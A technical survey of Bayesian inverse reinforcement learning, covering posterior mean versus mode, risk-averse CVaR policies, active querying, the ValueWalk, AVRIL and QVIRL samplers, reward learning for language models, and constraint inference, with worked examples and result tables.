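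The theorem makes the algorithms' priors explicit, so researchers can change them. Giving MaxEnt a Gaussian prior reduced its policy loss from 0.33 to 0.19 in a gridworld with 36 reward weights. But the theorem doesn't show that all these algorithms are Bayesian, because any objective can be exponentiated and called a likelihood. Apart from MaxEnt's, the functions in the table do not generally give probabilities that sum to one over the possible demonstrations. Some of them also have trivial MAP rewards.

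### Experiments comparing the mean and the mode

Choi and Kim compared the posterior mean and mode in gridworlds, using the same Boltzmann likelihood for both. They estimated the mean with MCMC and found the mode by gradient search. The table gives the policy loss for each problem size.

| Number of weights | Mean, uniform prior | Mode, uniform prior | Mean, Gaussian prior | Mode, Gaussian prior |
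|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 1.38 | 0.13 | 2.21 | 0.16 |
| 64 | 0.35 | 1.63 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 144 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| 256 | 2.24 | 1.34 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

They conclude that the mode was "consistently better" in both policy loss and weight error. That is correct for the Gaussian prior. With the uniform prior, however, the mode had a larger policy loss than the mean in the 64-weight problem and a larger weight error in all four problems. With 144 weights, its weight error was 8.46, compared with 5.67 for the mean.

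If the prior and likelihood are both correct, no method can beat the exact posterior mean's policy loss on average. The Gaussian results seem to contradict this theorem, because the Gaussian prior had generated the weights. However, the demonstrator was optimal, so the Boltzmann likelihood was wrong. The sampler may also have stopped before its average was accurate, and each result covers only ten training sets. The experiment therefore favours gradient search over MCMC as a practical method, but it is weaker evidence about the exact mean and mode.

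Gradient search was also much faster because it needed fewer iterations and did not have to plan in every one. The difference grew with the number of weights, and Choi and Kim report no MCMC results for 576 or 1,024 weights.

The second test was a car race with 3,150 states and five reward weights. The "fast" expert received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and 0.1 for each step at high speed on the track. Both methods overestimated the reward for speed, at 0.32 for the mean and 0.29 for the mode. The small difference between these estimates had a large effect on behaviour, because when the reward for speed is too high, the car keeps driving around instead of finishing.

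| Policy | Steps to goal | Steps at high speed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | 20.4 | 12.4 |
| Mode | 24.8 | 16.0 |
| Mean | 33.0 | 22.2 |

Both methods recovered the policy of a second expert, who preferred to drive slowly. In the later Bayesian REX experiments, Brown and colleagues got higher scores with the mean reward in three of five Atari games and with the MAP reward in the other two.

### The case against the mode

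The mode is the point with the highest density, but the region around it may contain little of the probability. In ten dimensions, a peak half as wide as another in every direction must be 1,024 times as high to hold the same probability. If it is 100 times as high, it contains the mode but only 9% of their combined probability.

The mode also depends on whether the observer expresses the reward as r or as log r. Suppose the posterior for log r is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The most probable value of log r is 0, which corresponds to r = 1, but the density of r itself peaks at 0.37. An agent that used the mode to choose between r and a guaranteed reward of 0.7 would therefore choose r if it took the mode of log r, and the guaranteed reward if it took the mode of r, although its beliefs are the same. The mean of r is 1.65 whichever way the posterior is expressed.

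When the posterior has several peaks, gradient search may find only a local one, and even the highest may be a poor summary. In the room with two objects, the two peaks are equally high, so the starting point of the search determines which object appears valuable and which worthless. The mean gives both objects the same reward, which is what the evidence supports. Ramachandran and Amir prefer the mean for this reason, although it can misdescribe the demonstrator if it falls between separate peaks, at an improbable reward.

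### Risk-averse policies

Two posteriors with the same mean lead to the same mean-reward policy, even if one includes a small chance of disaster. Risk-averse methods therefore evaluate a policy by the worst part of its return distribution. The value at risk is a quantile, such as the return that a policy exceeds under 95% of sampled rewards. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the remaining 5%, so it also measures how bad the worst cases are.

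Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, choose a policy that maximises

λ × (expected return) + (1 − λ) × CVaR.

Setting λ = 1 gives the mean-reward policy, and lower values give more weight to the worst cases. Optimising the value at risk is NP-hard, but this objective leads to a linear program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. Instead of searching over policies directly, the program searches over u(s,a), the discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s. The return under each sampled reward is linear in u. If q is the fraction of cases that count as the worst, then CVaR is the maximum over a number z of

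z − (1/q) × average of max(0, z − return),

which linear constraints can also express.

In one of their examples, a factory can replace machine parts at a fairly predictable cost or do nothing, which is usually cheap but occasionally very expensive. The mean-reward policy never replaces parts. The policy for λ = 0 and q = 0.01 sometimes replaces them in the second and third stages of ageing and always does in the fourth. Choosing at random in the middle stages hedges by limiting the cost under several different rewards.

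Bajgar and colleagues (2026) measured how much this kind of caution helps on 100 random gridworlds. They used accurate MCMC samples and a faster approximation, QVIRL. In the table, 0 is the return of a random policy and 100 is the best possible return under the true reward. The last two columns use the accurate posterior for every policy.

| Policy | True reward | Posterior average | Worst 10% of posterior |
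|---|---|---|---|
| MCMC, mean reward | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| MCMC, CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, mean reward | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| Optimal for true reward | 100.0 | 64.0 | −4.1 |

With accurate samples, optimising CVaR raised the worst-case average by 2.2 points and lowered the overall average by 4.4. With QVIRL, it raised the worst-case average by only 0.7 points and lowered the overall average by 16.8, probably because the approximation is less accurate for extreme rewards. The truly optimal policy scores badly under the posterior because it enters states that the demonstrations never covered, where a cautious observer has to allow for negative rewards.

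### Bounds on a policy's loss

We can also use the posterior to check a policy obtained another way, including one based on the mode. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compute the policy's loss under each sampled reward and take a high quantile of the losses, moving up slightly to allow for sampling error. With 1,000 samples, their formula uses the 961st smallest loss as a 95% confidence upper bound on the 0.95 quantile. The formula assumes independent samples, so correlation between successive MCMC samples can make the stated confidence too high.

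Brown and Niekum tested the method on 200 random 9 × 9 grids. The average error of the bound was 0.94 after one demonstration and 0.13 after nine. An older bound, which does not use a posterior, had average errors of 142.59 and 47.53, and would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94. The Bayesian bound was at least as large as the true loss in 98% of trials.

This precision depends on the model of the demonstrator. When 20% of the demonstrator's actions were random and the observer assumed α = 50, the method often underestimated the loss. Values of α above 1 and up to 10 gave reliable bounds.

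### Choosing what to ask

An observer who can request demonstrations should ask about situations where the answer is likely to improve the policy. Brown and colleagues' *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* introduces ActiveVaR, which computes the loss of the MAP policy from each state under every sampled reward. The observer asks about the state where a high quantile of this loss is largest, and stops when that quantile is below a chosen threshold in every state. In a related test where people criticised the robot's behaviour, choosing a question took 0.01 seconds, compared with 866 seconds for Cui and Niekum's earlier method, though the earlier method learned more from each question.

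Uncertainty about the demonstrator's next action is a less reliable guide. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) describes a gridworld with a "jail" that the agent can never leave. All actions there are equally good, so a Boltzmann demonstrator chooses at random. A method that queries states where actions are unpredictable keeps querying the jail and learns nothing.

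Their own method, PAC-EIG, asks about the state where the answer should reveal most about the policy's mistakes. The aim is a policy that is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning that its loss is below ε with posterior probability at least 1 − δ. If no policy meets this standard yet, some state must have a probability of at least δ/n that the current policy's action there is worse than the best one by (1 − γ)ε or more. There is also a chance that the current action is optimal. These two possibilities predict different behaviour from the demonstrator, so an observation in that state provides at least

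δ(1 − e^(−α(1−γ)ε))² / (4|A|²(|A| − 1)³n)

units of information on average, where |A| is the number of actions. The observer's initial uncertainty about the mistakes is finite, at most log 3 × n|A|(|A| − 1). Dividing this by the minimum gain gives an upper bound on the expected number of questions.

According to Bajgar and colleagues, this is the first such guarantee for active IRL with noisy demonstrations. The bound on the number of questions is polynomial in the number of states and actions, but it is about 1.5 trillion for 100 states, four actions, α = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1. In an experiment with 100 states and α = 4, a variant that gives more weight to frequently visited states reached the same standard within 50 questions. The plain method performed about as well as ActiveVaR. The guarantee assumes that α is known and that the prior and the Boltzmann model are correct.

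A learner can ask the demonstrator for a single action or a whole trajectory. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2024) found that one trajectory was more useful than one action, but less useful than the same number of separately chosen actions. The better choice therefore depends on how much of the demonstrator's time each takes.

An overconfident posterior can also stop an active learner from improving. In the 2026 gridworld tests, Bajgar and colleagues found that Chan and van der Schaar's variational method stopped improving after ten questions, while QVIRL nearly matched accurate MCMC sampling. The older method's 90% intervals contained the true reward only 52% of the time, compared with 90% for QVIRL.

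## How can the cost of planning at every sampling step be avoided?

A sampler can avoid most of the planning by proposing action values first and then computing the reward they imply. ValueWalk, which works this way, has the correct long-run distribution in finite environments, but it still takes hours on small control tasks. Variational methods replace sampling with an optimisation that often takes minutes. Their accuracy depends on the approximations they use, and the best-known method can produce a distribution over rewards that is far too narrow.

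### Why every new reward needs a plan

The Boltzmann likelihood depends on Q* values, so a sampler has to solve the Bellman equation for every reward it proposes. PolicyWalk reduces this work, but it needs a finite set of states and known transition probabilities.

In larger environments, a neural network usually has to approximate the Q* values. Chan and van der Schaar point out that training such a network for a single reward can take hours, and a sampler would have to repeat this thousands of times. At three hours each, 10,000 proposals would take more than three years. Gradient-based methods also require the derivative of the Q* values with respect to the reward, which would mean differentiating through every update of the training run.

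Bayesian REX avoids planning by using preferences instead of demonstrations, and kernel density methods do the planning in advance. Other methods keep both the demonstrations and the Boltzmann model.

### Leaving out distant states

An early remedy was to infer fewer rewards. Michini and How (2012), in *Improving the efficiency of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning*, argued that a few demonstrations cannot determine the reward over a large state space, so inference should focus on states similar to those the expert visited. A kernel function measures this similarity, and, according to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), only sufficiently similar states are included. In Michini and How's experiments, the modified algorithm converged substantially faster than the original and found equally good solutions.

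The saving comes mainly from taking fewer sampling steps, because each proposed reward still needs its own Q* values. The restriction can also discard evidence. If a demonstrator takes a detour around a state, that state is probably bad, but a narrow kernel could exclude it because the demonstrator never went there.

Michini's longer treatment, *Bayesian Nonparametric Reward Learning from Demonstration* (2013), pairs the kernel with a cooling schedule. Such schedules usually make a random walk less likely to accept a worse point as it proceeds. This helps the walk settle on a peak, but its samples no longer represent the original posterior. The thesis also approximates the planning step, for example with real-time dynamic programming, which focuses updates on states that simulated runs reach.

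### Sampling values and recovering rewards

ValueWalk, which Bajgar and colleagues introduced in 2024, proposes a complete set of Q-values and rearranges the Bellman equation to find the reward:

R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σ_s′ T(s,a,s′) · max_a′ Q(s′,a′)

Everything on the right-hand side is already available, so one pass through the states and actions gives the reward. The sampler then evaluates the prior at this reward and the likelihood at the proposed Q-values, without solving for an optimal policy.

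If rewards depend only on the state, the sampler can sample one value V(s) per state, the best return available from that state. In the left–right example, suppose the sampler proposes values of 3.6 for the start, 5 for the right-hand state and 0 for the left-hand state. The right-hand reward is then 5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0.5, the left-hand reward is 0, and the start reward is 3.6 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 5 = 0.

Raising the right-hand value to 6 while keeping the other two fixed would imply a reward of −0.72 at the start, where the example specifies 0, so the proposal would be impossible. The same difficulty arises when many states share a few reward parameters. In their study of active learning, Bajgar and colleagues found ValueWalk unsuitable for a 36-state grid with only three unknown rewards, and used PolicyWalk instead. Almost any set of 36 freely chosen values would imply different rewards for states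 that should share one.

### The determinant

The sampler also has to correct for how the conversion stretches some regions of reward space more than others. Let P̄ be the matrix of probabilities that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, where the best action is a′. In matrix form, R = (I − γP̄)Q, and the prior density of a set of Q-values is

p_Q(Q) = p_R(R) · det(I − γP̄).

In a two-state example, an agent can stay or switch in each state, γ is 0.9, and rewards depend on the action as well as the state. The determinant is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 if staying is best in both states, and 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 if switching is best in both. Without the determinant correction, the sampler would overweight rewards that favour staying by a factor of 19 relative to rewards that favour switching.

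Bajgar and colleagues nevertheless report that leaving out the determinant made no significant difference to their samples. When they keep it, they recompute it only if the optimal policy changes.

Their soundness theorem concerns detailed balance, which holds when a random walk at its target distribution makes each move as often as the reverse move. If the walk over Q-values satisfies detailed balance for the Q-value posterior, the corresponding walk over rewards satisfies it for the reward posterior. The proof relies on a one-to-one correspondence between rewards and sets of optimal Q-values. Changing variables multiplies the target density and the transition density by the same determinant, so the determinants cancel. The walk's samples therefore approach the true posterior, provided the walk can reach every region.

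The theorem does not give the number of steps this takes. Working with Q-values makes the Boltzmann log-likelihood concave, because it becomes a linear term minus the log of a sum of exponentials. But the maximum in the Bellman equation moves into the prior and can make it lose its concavity. Changing variables can't remove a bottleneck either, because a region of low probability that separates two groups of rewards also separates their Q-values.

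### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

The conversion is also easy to differentiate, so ValueWalk can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which gives the current point a random momentum and simulates its motion using the gradient of the log-density. A proposal can land far away and still have a good chance of acceptance. In an ordinary random walk, large jumps are often rejected and small ones produce nearly identical samples. Bajgar and colleagues use the no-U-turn sampler, a version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo that stops the simulated path when it starts to turn back.

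To make the gradient smooth, the method replaces the maximum over next actions with a softmax average, which gives most of the weight to the best action. The determinant formula is exact for the maximum but approximate for the average, because the average's weights also change with the Q-values.

### Measured sampling times

Bajgar and colleagues compared ValueWalk with PolicyWalk on three sizes of gridworld. They also ran PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which separates the benefit of better proposals from the benefit of avoiding planning. The table gives the seconds of computation per effective sample. (Successive samples from a random walk are correlated, so the number of effective samples is the number of independent samples that would carry the same information.)

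| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

With 144 states, ValueWalk was 320 times as fast as PolicyWalk. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo accounts for a factor of about 13, and working with values for a further factor of 24. At these rates, 1,000 effective samples would take PolicyWalk nearly three days and ValueWalk 13 minutes. PolicyWalk's times grew much faster with grid size than ValueWalk's, but three grid sizes are too few to establish how the times grow in general.

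On the smallest grid, the two samplers' distributions did not differ significantly for any of the nine rewards. The posterior was far from a set of independent normal distributions. The demonstrator headed for a terminal goal state, which could mean that the goal had a positive reward or that the demonstrator was escaping negative rewards elsewhere. A negative reward at the goal was therefore plausible only if other states' rewards were negative too.

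### Continuous states

When the states are continuous, ValueWalk samples the parameters of a neural network that outputs Q-values. It computes the implied rewards at a chosen set of points and evaluates the prior there. The printed algorithm for this case has no determinant, and the number of network parameters need not match the number of rewards. The soundness theorem therefore does not cover this case, and Bajgar and colleagues call the resulting density approximate.

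They tested this version on three simulated control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a double pendulum, and landing a spacecraft. ValueWalk reached near-expert performance with fewer demonstrations than AVRIL, Chan and van der Schaar's variational method. But training took 2 to 19 hours, compared with 1 to 5 minutes for AVRIL, even though ValueWalk's networks were smaller. Once trained, the ValueWalk agent could choose an action in less than a millisecond.

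### AVRIL's single Q-function

Variational inference chooses a convenient family of distributions and searches it for the member closest to the posterior. If q(R) is a candidate, the search maximises

E_q[log P(D | R)] − KL(q(R) ‖ P(R)).

The first term measures how well q fits the demonstrations, and the second keeps q close to the prior. The exact posterior maximises this objective over all possible distributions. But computing the first term still requires the Q* values of every reward that q might produce.

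AVRIL avoids this by training two networks together. One gives the mean and variance of a normal distribution for each reward, and the other gives a single Q-function, Q_θ. For each demonstrated step from (s,a) to (s′,a′), the objective adds

log P(a | s, Q_θ) − KL(q(R(s,a)) ‖ P(R(s,a))) + λ log q(δ),

where δ = Q_θ(s,a) − γQ_θ(s′,a′) is the reward that the Q-function implies for that step, and λ controls how closely the two networks must agree.

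Chan and van der Schaar themselves call joint optimisation "theoretically suspect", because one Q-function can't represent a whole distribution over rewards. *X-KD* (2026), which uses the same objective to train one language model from another, also notes that the likelihood is not conditioned on the reward; only the λ term connects the two.

The printed objective allows a direct calculation of how wide AVRIL's distribution should be. Suppose the prior for a reward is a standard normal distribution and the implied reward δ is 0. The terms that depend on the variance σ² of q are then

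½(1 − λ) log σ² − ½σ²,

which are largest at σ² = 1 − λ. A hundred identical steps would multiply both terms by 100 and leave the best variance unchanged. In a Bayesian posterior, by contrast, the prior counts only once, so more data can reduce the uncertainty. If λ is above 1, the objective increases without limit as σ shrinks to zero, whatever the value of δ. (An implementation that counts the λ term more often than the prior term lowers this threshold.)

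Bajgar and colleagues saw similar sensitivity to λ in a nine-state gridworld, using a version of AVRIL with access to the transition probabilities. With λ = 0.2, the standard deviation was below 0.2 in five of the nine states, where accurate sampling gave values between 40 and 64. Raising λ to 0.5 reduced it to below 0.001 in eight states, and lowering λ to 0.1 essentially returned the prior.

### What a posterior that is too narrow loses

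An agent needs the width of the posterior to judge when a shortcut is too risky. In one of Bajgar and colleagues' examples, an agent can reach a goal quickly through a tile with an unknown reward or take a longer route. At the posterior mean reward, the shortcut is worth 8.0 and the detour 5.2. If the agent subtracts two standard deviations from the unknown reward, the shortcut's value drops to 2.7 and the agent takes the detour. If the standard deviation were less than about half as large, this cautious agent would take the shortcut.

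AVRIL also estimated the mean reward poorly. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the maximum is 100, the policy that was optimal for AVRIL's mean reward scored −22.2 across the 100 random 8 × 8 gridworlds, while the policy from ValueWalk's samples scored 75.4. The researchers had chosen λ by comparing AVRIL with accurate samples on ten other grids, an advantage an ordinary user would not have.

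Active learning depends even more directly on the width, because the observer chooses questions by their expected effect on its uncertainty. In their active-learning study, Bajgar and colleagues tried AVRIL, Chan and van der Schaar's method, and found its uncertainty estimates unreliable for choosing questions, though they gave no figures. They used MCMC instead, which took about 20 seconds per question to collect 200 samples. In the later gridworld tests, AVRIL stopped improving after ten questions, which supports their finding.

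AVRIL also has no distribution over Q-values, which most methods for choosing questions require. To include it in those later tests, the researchers had to draw rewards from its distribution and plan for each one, which is the computation AVRIL was designed to avoid.

These criticisms come from the developers of competing methods, but AVRIL's original tests do not refute them. Chan and van der Schaar applied it to intensive-care records, where it predicted doctors' decisions about ventilation and antibiotics more accurately than the other imitation methods they tested. This shows that the learned Q-function gives a good policy. In their gridworld, AVRIL's approximate posterior over the reward was widest in states the demonstrator had rarely visited, which is reasonable, but they did not compare it with the exact posterior.

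### QVIRL

QVIRL (Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning; Bajgar et al., 2026) combines ValueWalk's change of variables with variational inference. It learns a joint normal distribution over Q-values, including the correlations between them, and converts it into a distribution over rewards.

The correlations matter because demonstrations often determine the difference between two rewards but not their average. Suppose r_R and r_L have independent standard normal priors, and the data measure their difference with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each reward then has a marginal posterior standard deviation of 0.71. Under the usual variational criterion, the best approximation that treats the rewards as independent gives each a standard deviation of only 0.10.

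For each state and action, QVIRL's neural network outputs the mean and standard deviation of the Q-value, and a short list of numbers called an embedding. State-action pairs with similar embeddings get strongly correlated Q-values. Training requires two main approximations.

The first approximation is for the value of the next state, which is not normally distributed because it is the maximum of several normal variables. QVIRL uses a method published by Clark in 1961, which combines the variables two at a time and replaces each maximum with a normal distribution of the same mean and variance. If two actions have independent, normally distributed values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the maximum has a mean of 0.564. A simpler version of QVIRL uses only the action with the highest mean. It would give 0 here, making the inferred reward too high by 0.9 × 0.564, or about 0.51.

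The likelihood also needs an approximation, because it averages the Boltzmann probability over uncertain Q-values. For two actions whose Q-values differ by Δ on average, with a standard deviation of s, the formula is

P(better action) ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(−αΔ / √(1 + 3α²s²/π²))).

In the left–right example with Δ = 2.7 and α = 1, the probability of going right is 0.937 if the Q-values are certain, but 0.80 if s = 3.

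### How accurate is QVIRL's posterior?

The main test used the 100 random gridworlds, with 25 demonstration steps in each. The table compares the results with accurate samples from ValueWalk. The Wasserstein distance measures how far the reward distributions are from ValueWalk's. The last column compares the predicted action probabilities, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

| Method | Average log-density of true reward | Wasserstein distance | Difference in predicted actions |
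|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | −2.43 | 0 | 0 |
| QVIRL | −2.44 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| AVRIL | −7.57 | 1.70 | 0.25 |

The log-densities show that AVRIL was badly wrong, but they are weak evidence of how much QVIRL learned. The researchers drew the true rewards from the prior, a normal distribution with mean −1 and, apparently, standard deviation 3. If the figures are averages per state, the prior alone would score about −2.52. Its 90% intervals would contain the true reward 90% of the time, as QVIRL's did. The Wasserstein distances are stronger evidence for QVIRL. For predicted actions, its advantage over AVRIL was small.

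The printed training objective can also leave the approximate posterior too uncertain. Standard variational inference averages the logarithm of the likelihood over the uncertain rewards, whereas QVIRL averages the probability of each choice and then takes the logarithm. Suppose the demonstrator in the left–right example goes right 50 times out of 100, α is 1, and both rewards have standard normal priors. The prior already predicts each direction half the time, so it fits the record as well as possible under QVIRL's objective. Keeping it unchanged also incurs no penalty, so the standard deviation of the gap between the two Q-values stays at 7.6. Under the exact posterior it would be about 0.2, because such an even split is strong evidence that the two actions are almost equally good.

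This calculation uses an extreme case. The gridworld tests had only 25 steps spread over 64 states, so the problem was unlikely to appear. It could matter more in large data sets with many similar choices.

### Learning from pixels

QVIRL can also learn from images. Bajgar and colleagues gave it 20 demonstrations each of the Atari games Pong and Space Invaders, and trained the image-processing layers together with the rest of the network. Bayesian REX also started from game frames, but it fixed its features before inferring the reward. Bajgar and colleagues compared QVIRL with behavioural cloning, which copies the demonstrator's actions directly, and IQ-Learn, which learns a single Q-function.

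| Method | Pong score | Space Invaders score |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 19.1 | 597 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 | 740 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 | 658 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 | 701 |

QVIRL performed nearly as well as IQ-Learn while also providing a distribution over rewards. It assigned the expert's actions in held-out games much higher probabilities than the other methods did. Training on a graphics processor took about 90 minutes for Pong and 7 hours for Space Invaders. In the smaller environments, QVIRL took 2 to 15 minutes on a single processor core.

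These scores measure the quality of play, and there is no accurate posterior to check the uncertainty estimates against. The researchers also designed the prior by hand, combining measures of similarity between image patches, motion and overall layout using weights they set separately for each game. In continuous environments, QVIRL also multiplies the prior term by an adjustable coefficient, so the width of its posterior no longer follows from Bayes' rule alone.

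### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning for language models

A language model can be treated as an agent whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next token, a word or part of a word. Adding a given token to the text always produces the same next state, so there is no uncertainty about transitions. *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (Cai, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) applies AVRIL's objective to text in this way. Its method, Approximated Variational Alignment (AVA), adds two outputs to a language model, one for Q-values and one for the mean and standard deviation of each token's reward.

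One version learns from example texts, and another learns from pairs in which a person chose one text and rejected the other. The posterior that the second version approximates is unclear. Cai and colleagues start from two posteriors, one given the chosen texts and the other given that the demonstrator did not produce the rejected texts. They add the KL divergences from q to both. The sum should include the prior term twice, but their printed bound includes it only once.

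That bound contains log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the rejected texts, but the training objective uses −log p. Reducing p from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises log(1 − p) by only 0.01 but raises −log p by 4.6, so the training objective can penalize rejected texts much more strongly than the bound would. An additional term pushes the average reward of chosen texts above that of rejected ones. The method also inherits AVRIL's single Q-function, so its reward distribution has no clear connection to the posterior in Bayes' rule.

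The behavioural model is also questionable, because the likelihood assumes that a demonstrator pursuing the inferred reward deliberately chose each token of the preferred text, when the annotators only chose between finished texts.

AVA may still be a useful way to train a reward model. In tests on three preference data sets with two small language models, it identified the chosen text more often than a standard Bradley-Terry model in every case, by between 0.25 and 7.3 percentage points. When Cai and colleagues used AVA to train a larger language model directly, its win rate against the standard method, direct preference optimisation, was only about one percentage point higher than its loss rate. They acknowledge that this is little improvement. All these tests use average rewards or the trained model's outputs, so they don't show whether the standard deviations are meaningful.

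*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) places a Gaussian prior on reward weights, uses the Bradley-Terry likelihood for pairs of outputs, and fits a variational distribution to the posterior. As in Bayesian REX, the likelihood requires no planning. If the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, the exact posterior is log-concave, so researchers could check the variational distribution against posterior samples from a random walk.

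## Why does inferring constraints tend to forbid too much?

Constraint inference means working out which states or actions a demonstrator must avoid, usually when the observer already knows the rest of the reward. Under the standard likelihood, forbidding something that the demonstrations don't contain never makes them less probable and usually makes them more probable. With a uniform prior, forbidding everything the demonstrator did not do is therefore always a MAP estimate. A prior that favours few constraints reduces this problem, as do demonstrations of several tasks.

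### A likelihood for hard constraints

Some behaviour is easier to explain with a rule than with a complicated reward. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) gives the example of a general car model that allows speeds of up to 500 km/h. A driver who never exceeds 100 km/h may simply want to arrive quickly while obeying a speed limit.

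Scobee and Sastry look for a set C of forbidden state-action pairs. It can rule out a state, an action, or every pair that has a certain feature. They use the MaxEnt likelihood for deterministic environments, so a trajectory τ with return R(τ) has the probability

P(τ | C) = exp(αR(τ)) / Z(C) if τ avoids C, and 0 otherwise.

The normaliser Z(C) is the sum of exp(αR(τ′)) over all trajectories τ′ that avoid C, so forbidding a trajectory removes its term from the sum and makes the remaining trajectories more probable.

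### Why forbidding everything unvisited fits best

Let m be the total probability, before the observer adds any constraints, of the trajectories that C would rule out. Removing them multiplies the normaliser by 1 − m. If none of the k demonstrated trajectories enters C, adding C therefore multiplies their likelihood by

(1 − m)^(−k).

This factor is never below 1, and it grows as C rules out more. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that if C can be any set, forbidding every state-action pair absent from the demonstrations always fits best. This is true even with the correct Boltzmann normaliser, whereas trivial rewards fit best when the normaliser is missing.

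Suppose a demonstrator can reach a goal by route A, B or C, with returns of −1, −2 and −4. With α = 1, it takes route B five times. Under the prior in the last column, each route has an independent 10% chance of being forbidden.

| Forbidden routes | Likelihood | Without normaliser | Posterior, uniform prior | Posterior, sparse prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.001 | e⁻¹⁰ | 0.001 | 0.016 |
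| A | 0.530 | e⁻¹⁰ | 0.346 | 0.812 |
| C | 0.001 | e⁻¹⁰ | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| A and C | 1 | e⁻¹⁰ | 0.652 | 0.170 |

The demonstrator keeps passing up route A, the best route, which is good evidence that it is forbidden. The evidence that route C is forbidden is weak, since few demonstrators would choose it anyway, but forbidding it still improves the fit. Without the normaliser, all four answers would fit equally well, and the demonstrations could only rule out constraints that they violate.

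The MAP estimate also overstates the evidence. Suppose the prior is uniform and trajectories through a state have a total probability of 0.1%. Observing 100 trajectories that miss the state raises the probability that it is forbidden from 0.5 to only 0.525, but the MAP set still includes it.

### Greedy selection

Scobee and Sastry avoid the trivial answer by adding constraints one at a time and stopping early:

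1. For each state, action and feature, compute the share of trajectories that would contain it at least once under the current constraints.
2. Among those that no demonstration contains, choose the one with the largest share.
3. Add it if this lowers the KL divergence between the observed trajectories and the model by more than a threshold. Otherwise stop.

Finding the best combination of constraints is NP-hard, but greedy selection comes reasonably close. After i steps, the chosen constraints rule out at least a fraction 1 − ((i−1)/i)^i of the probability that the best i constraints would rule out. This fraction is 75% for two constraints and never less than 63%. The guarantee covers only how well the constraints fit, so the chosen constraints may still be false.

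Adding a constraint that rules out a share m of the remaining trajectory probability lowers the divergence by −log(1 − m), however many demonstrations there are. Scobee and Sastry's stopping rule, with its threshold of 0.1, therefore accepts a constraint only if m is more than 9.5%.

On a 9 × 9 grid where the agent wanted a short path to a goal, the method correctly identified constraints on a feature, an action and states from 100 demonstrations. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent heading for that goal would almost never do it. Lower thresholds produced more false constraints, and more demonstrations produced fewer. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model matched the observed trajectories closely, but many of its constraints were false.

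In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The researchers had learned the reward from recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle. The method detected the obstacle but marked only some of its cells as forbidden, since forbidding those already made visits to the others unlikely. It also added three false constraints.

### A sparse prior

A prior that makes constraints rare also prevents the trivial answer. Suppose each state has an independent prior probability q of being forbidden. Consider a state that no demonstration visits, and let m be the share of the model's trajectory probability that passes through it, given the other constraints. The odds that the state is forbidden are then

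q/(1 − q) × (1 − m)^(−k).

With m = 0.05 and q = 0.1, the odds that the state is forbidden start at 1 to 9. Twenty demonstrations that avoid it multiply the starting odds by 2.8, giving a probability of 0.24, and 100 multiply them by 169, giving 0.95. This confidence is reasonable, because 100 trajectories would all miss the state only 0.6% of the time if it were permitted.

The state becomes more likely forbidden than not after 43 demonstrations. If m were 0.001, that would take about 2,200 demonstrations. A sparse prior therefore leaves rarely visited states permitted until there is enough evidence against them.

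Scobee and Sastry's threshold, by contrast, acts like a prior that shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. With 100 demonstrations, a threshold of 0.1 has the same effect as a prior probability of about 1 in 22,000 for each constraint. Their rule would never forbid a state with m = 0.05, even after a million trajectories had missed it.

A sparse prior does not protect against a wrong model of the demonstrator. In the three-route example, suppose everyone knows that route A is closed, and the demonstrator takes route B 50 times. If the demonstrator's α is 2, it would take route C only 1.8% of the time even if C were permitted, so 50 trips without C are unsurprising. An observer who assumes α = 1 would expect a permitted route C to be taken 12% of the time, and therefore assigns probability 0.98 to C being forbidden, compared with 0.22 under the correct α.

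### Learned constraint functions

Checking every state and action separately works only in small environments. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replace the list of constraints with a neural network ζ(s,a), whose output ranges from 0 (forbidden) to 1 (permitted). Writing ζ(τ) for the product of the outputs along a trajectory, the gradient of the average log-likelihood is

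(average of ∇log ζ(τ) over demonstrations) − (average of ∇log ζ(τ) over the model's trajectories).

The first term raises the network's output on the demonstrator's trajectories, and the second lowers it on those of an agent seeking the known reward under the current constraints. The method therefore alternates between training this agent and updating the network. To discourage overfitting, it also penalises outputs below 1 on both kinds of trajectory, which has much the same effect as a sparse prior.

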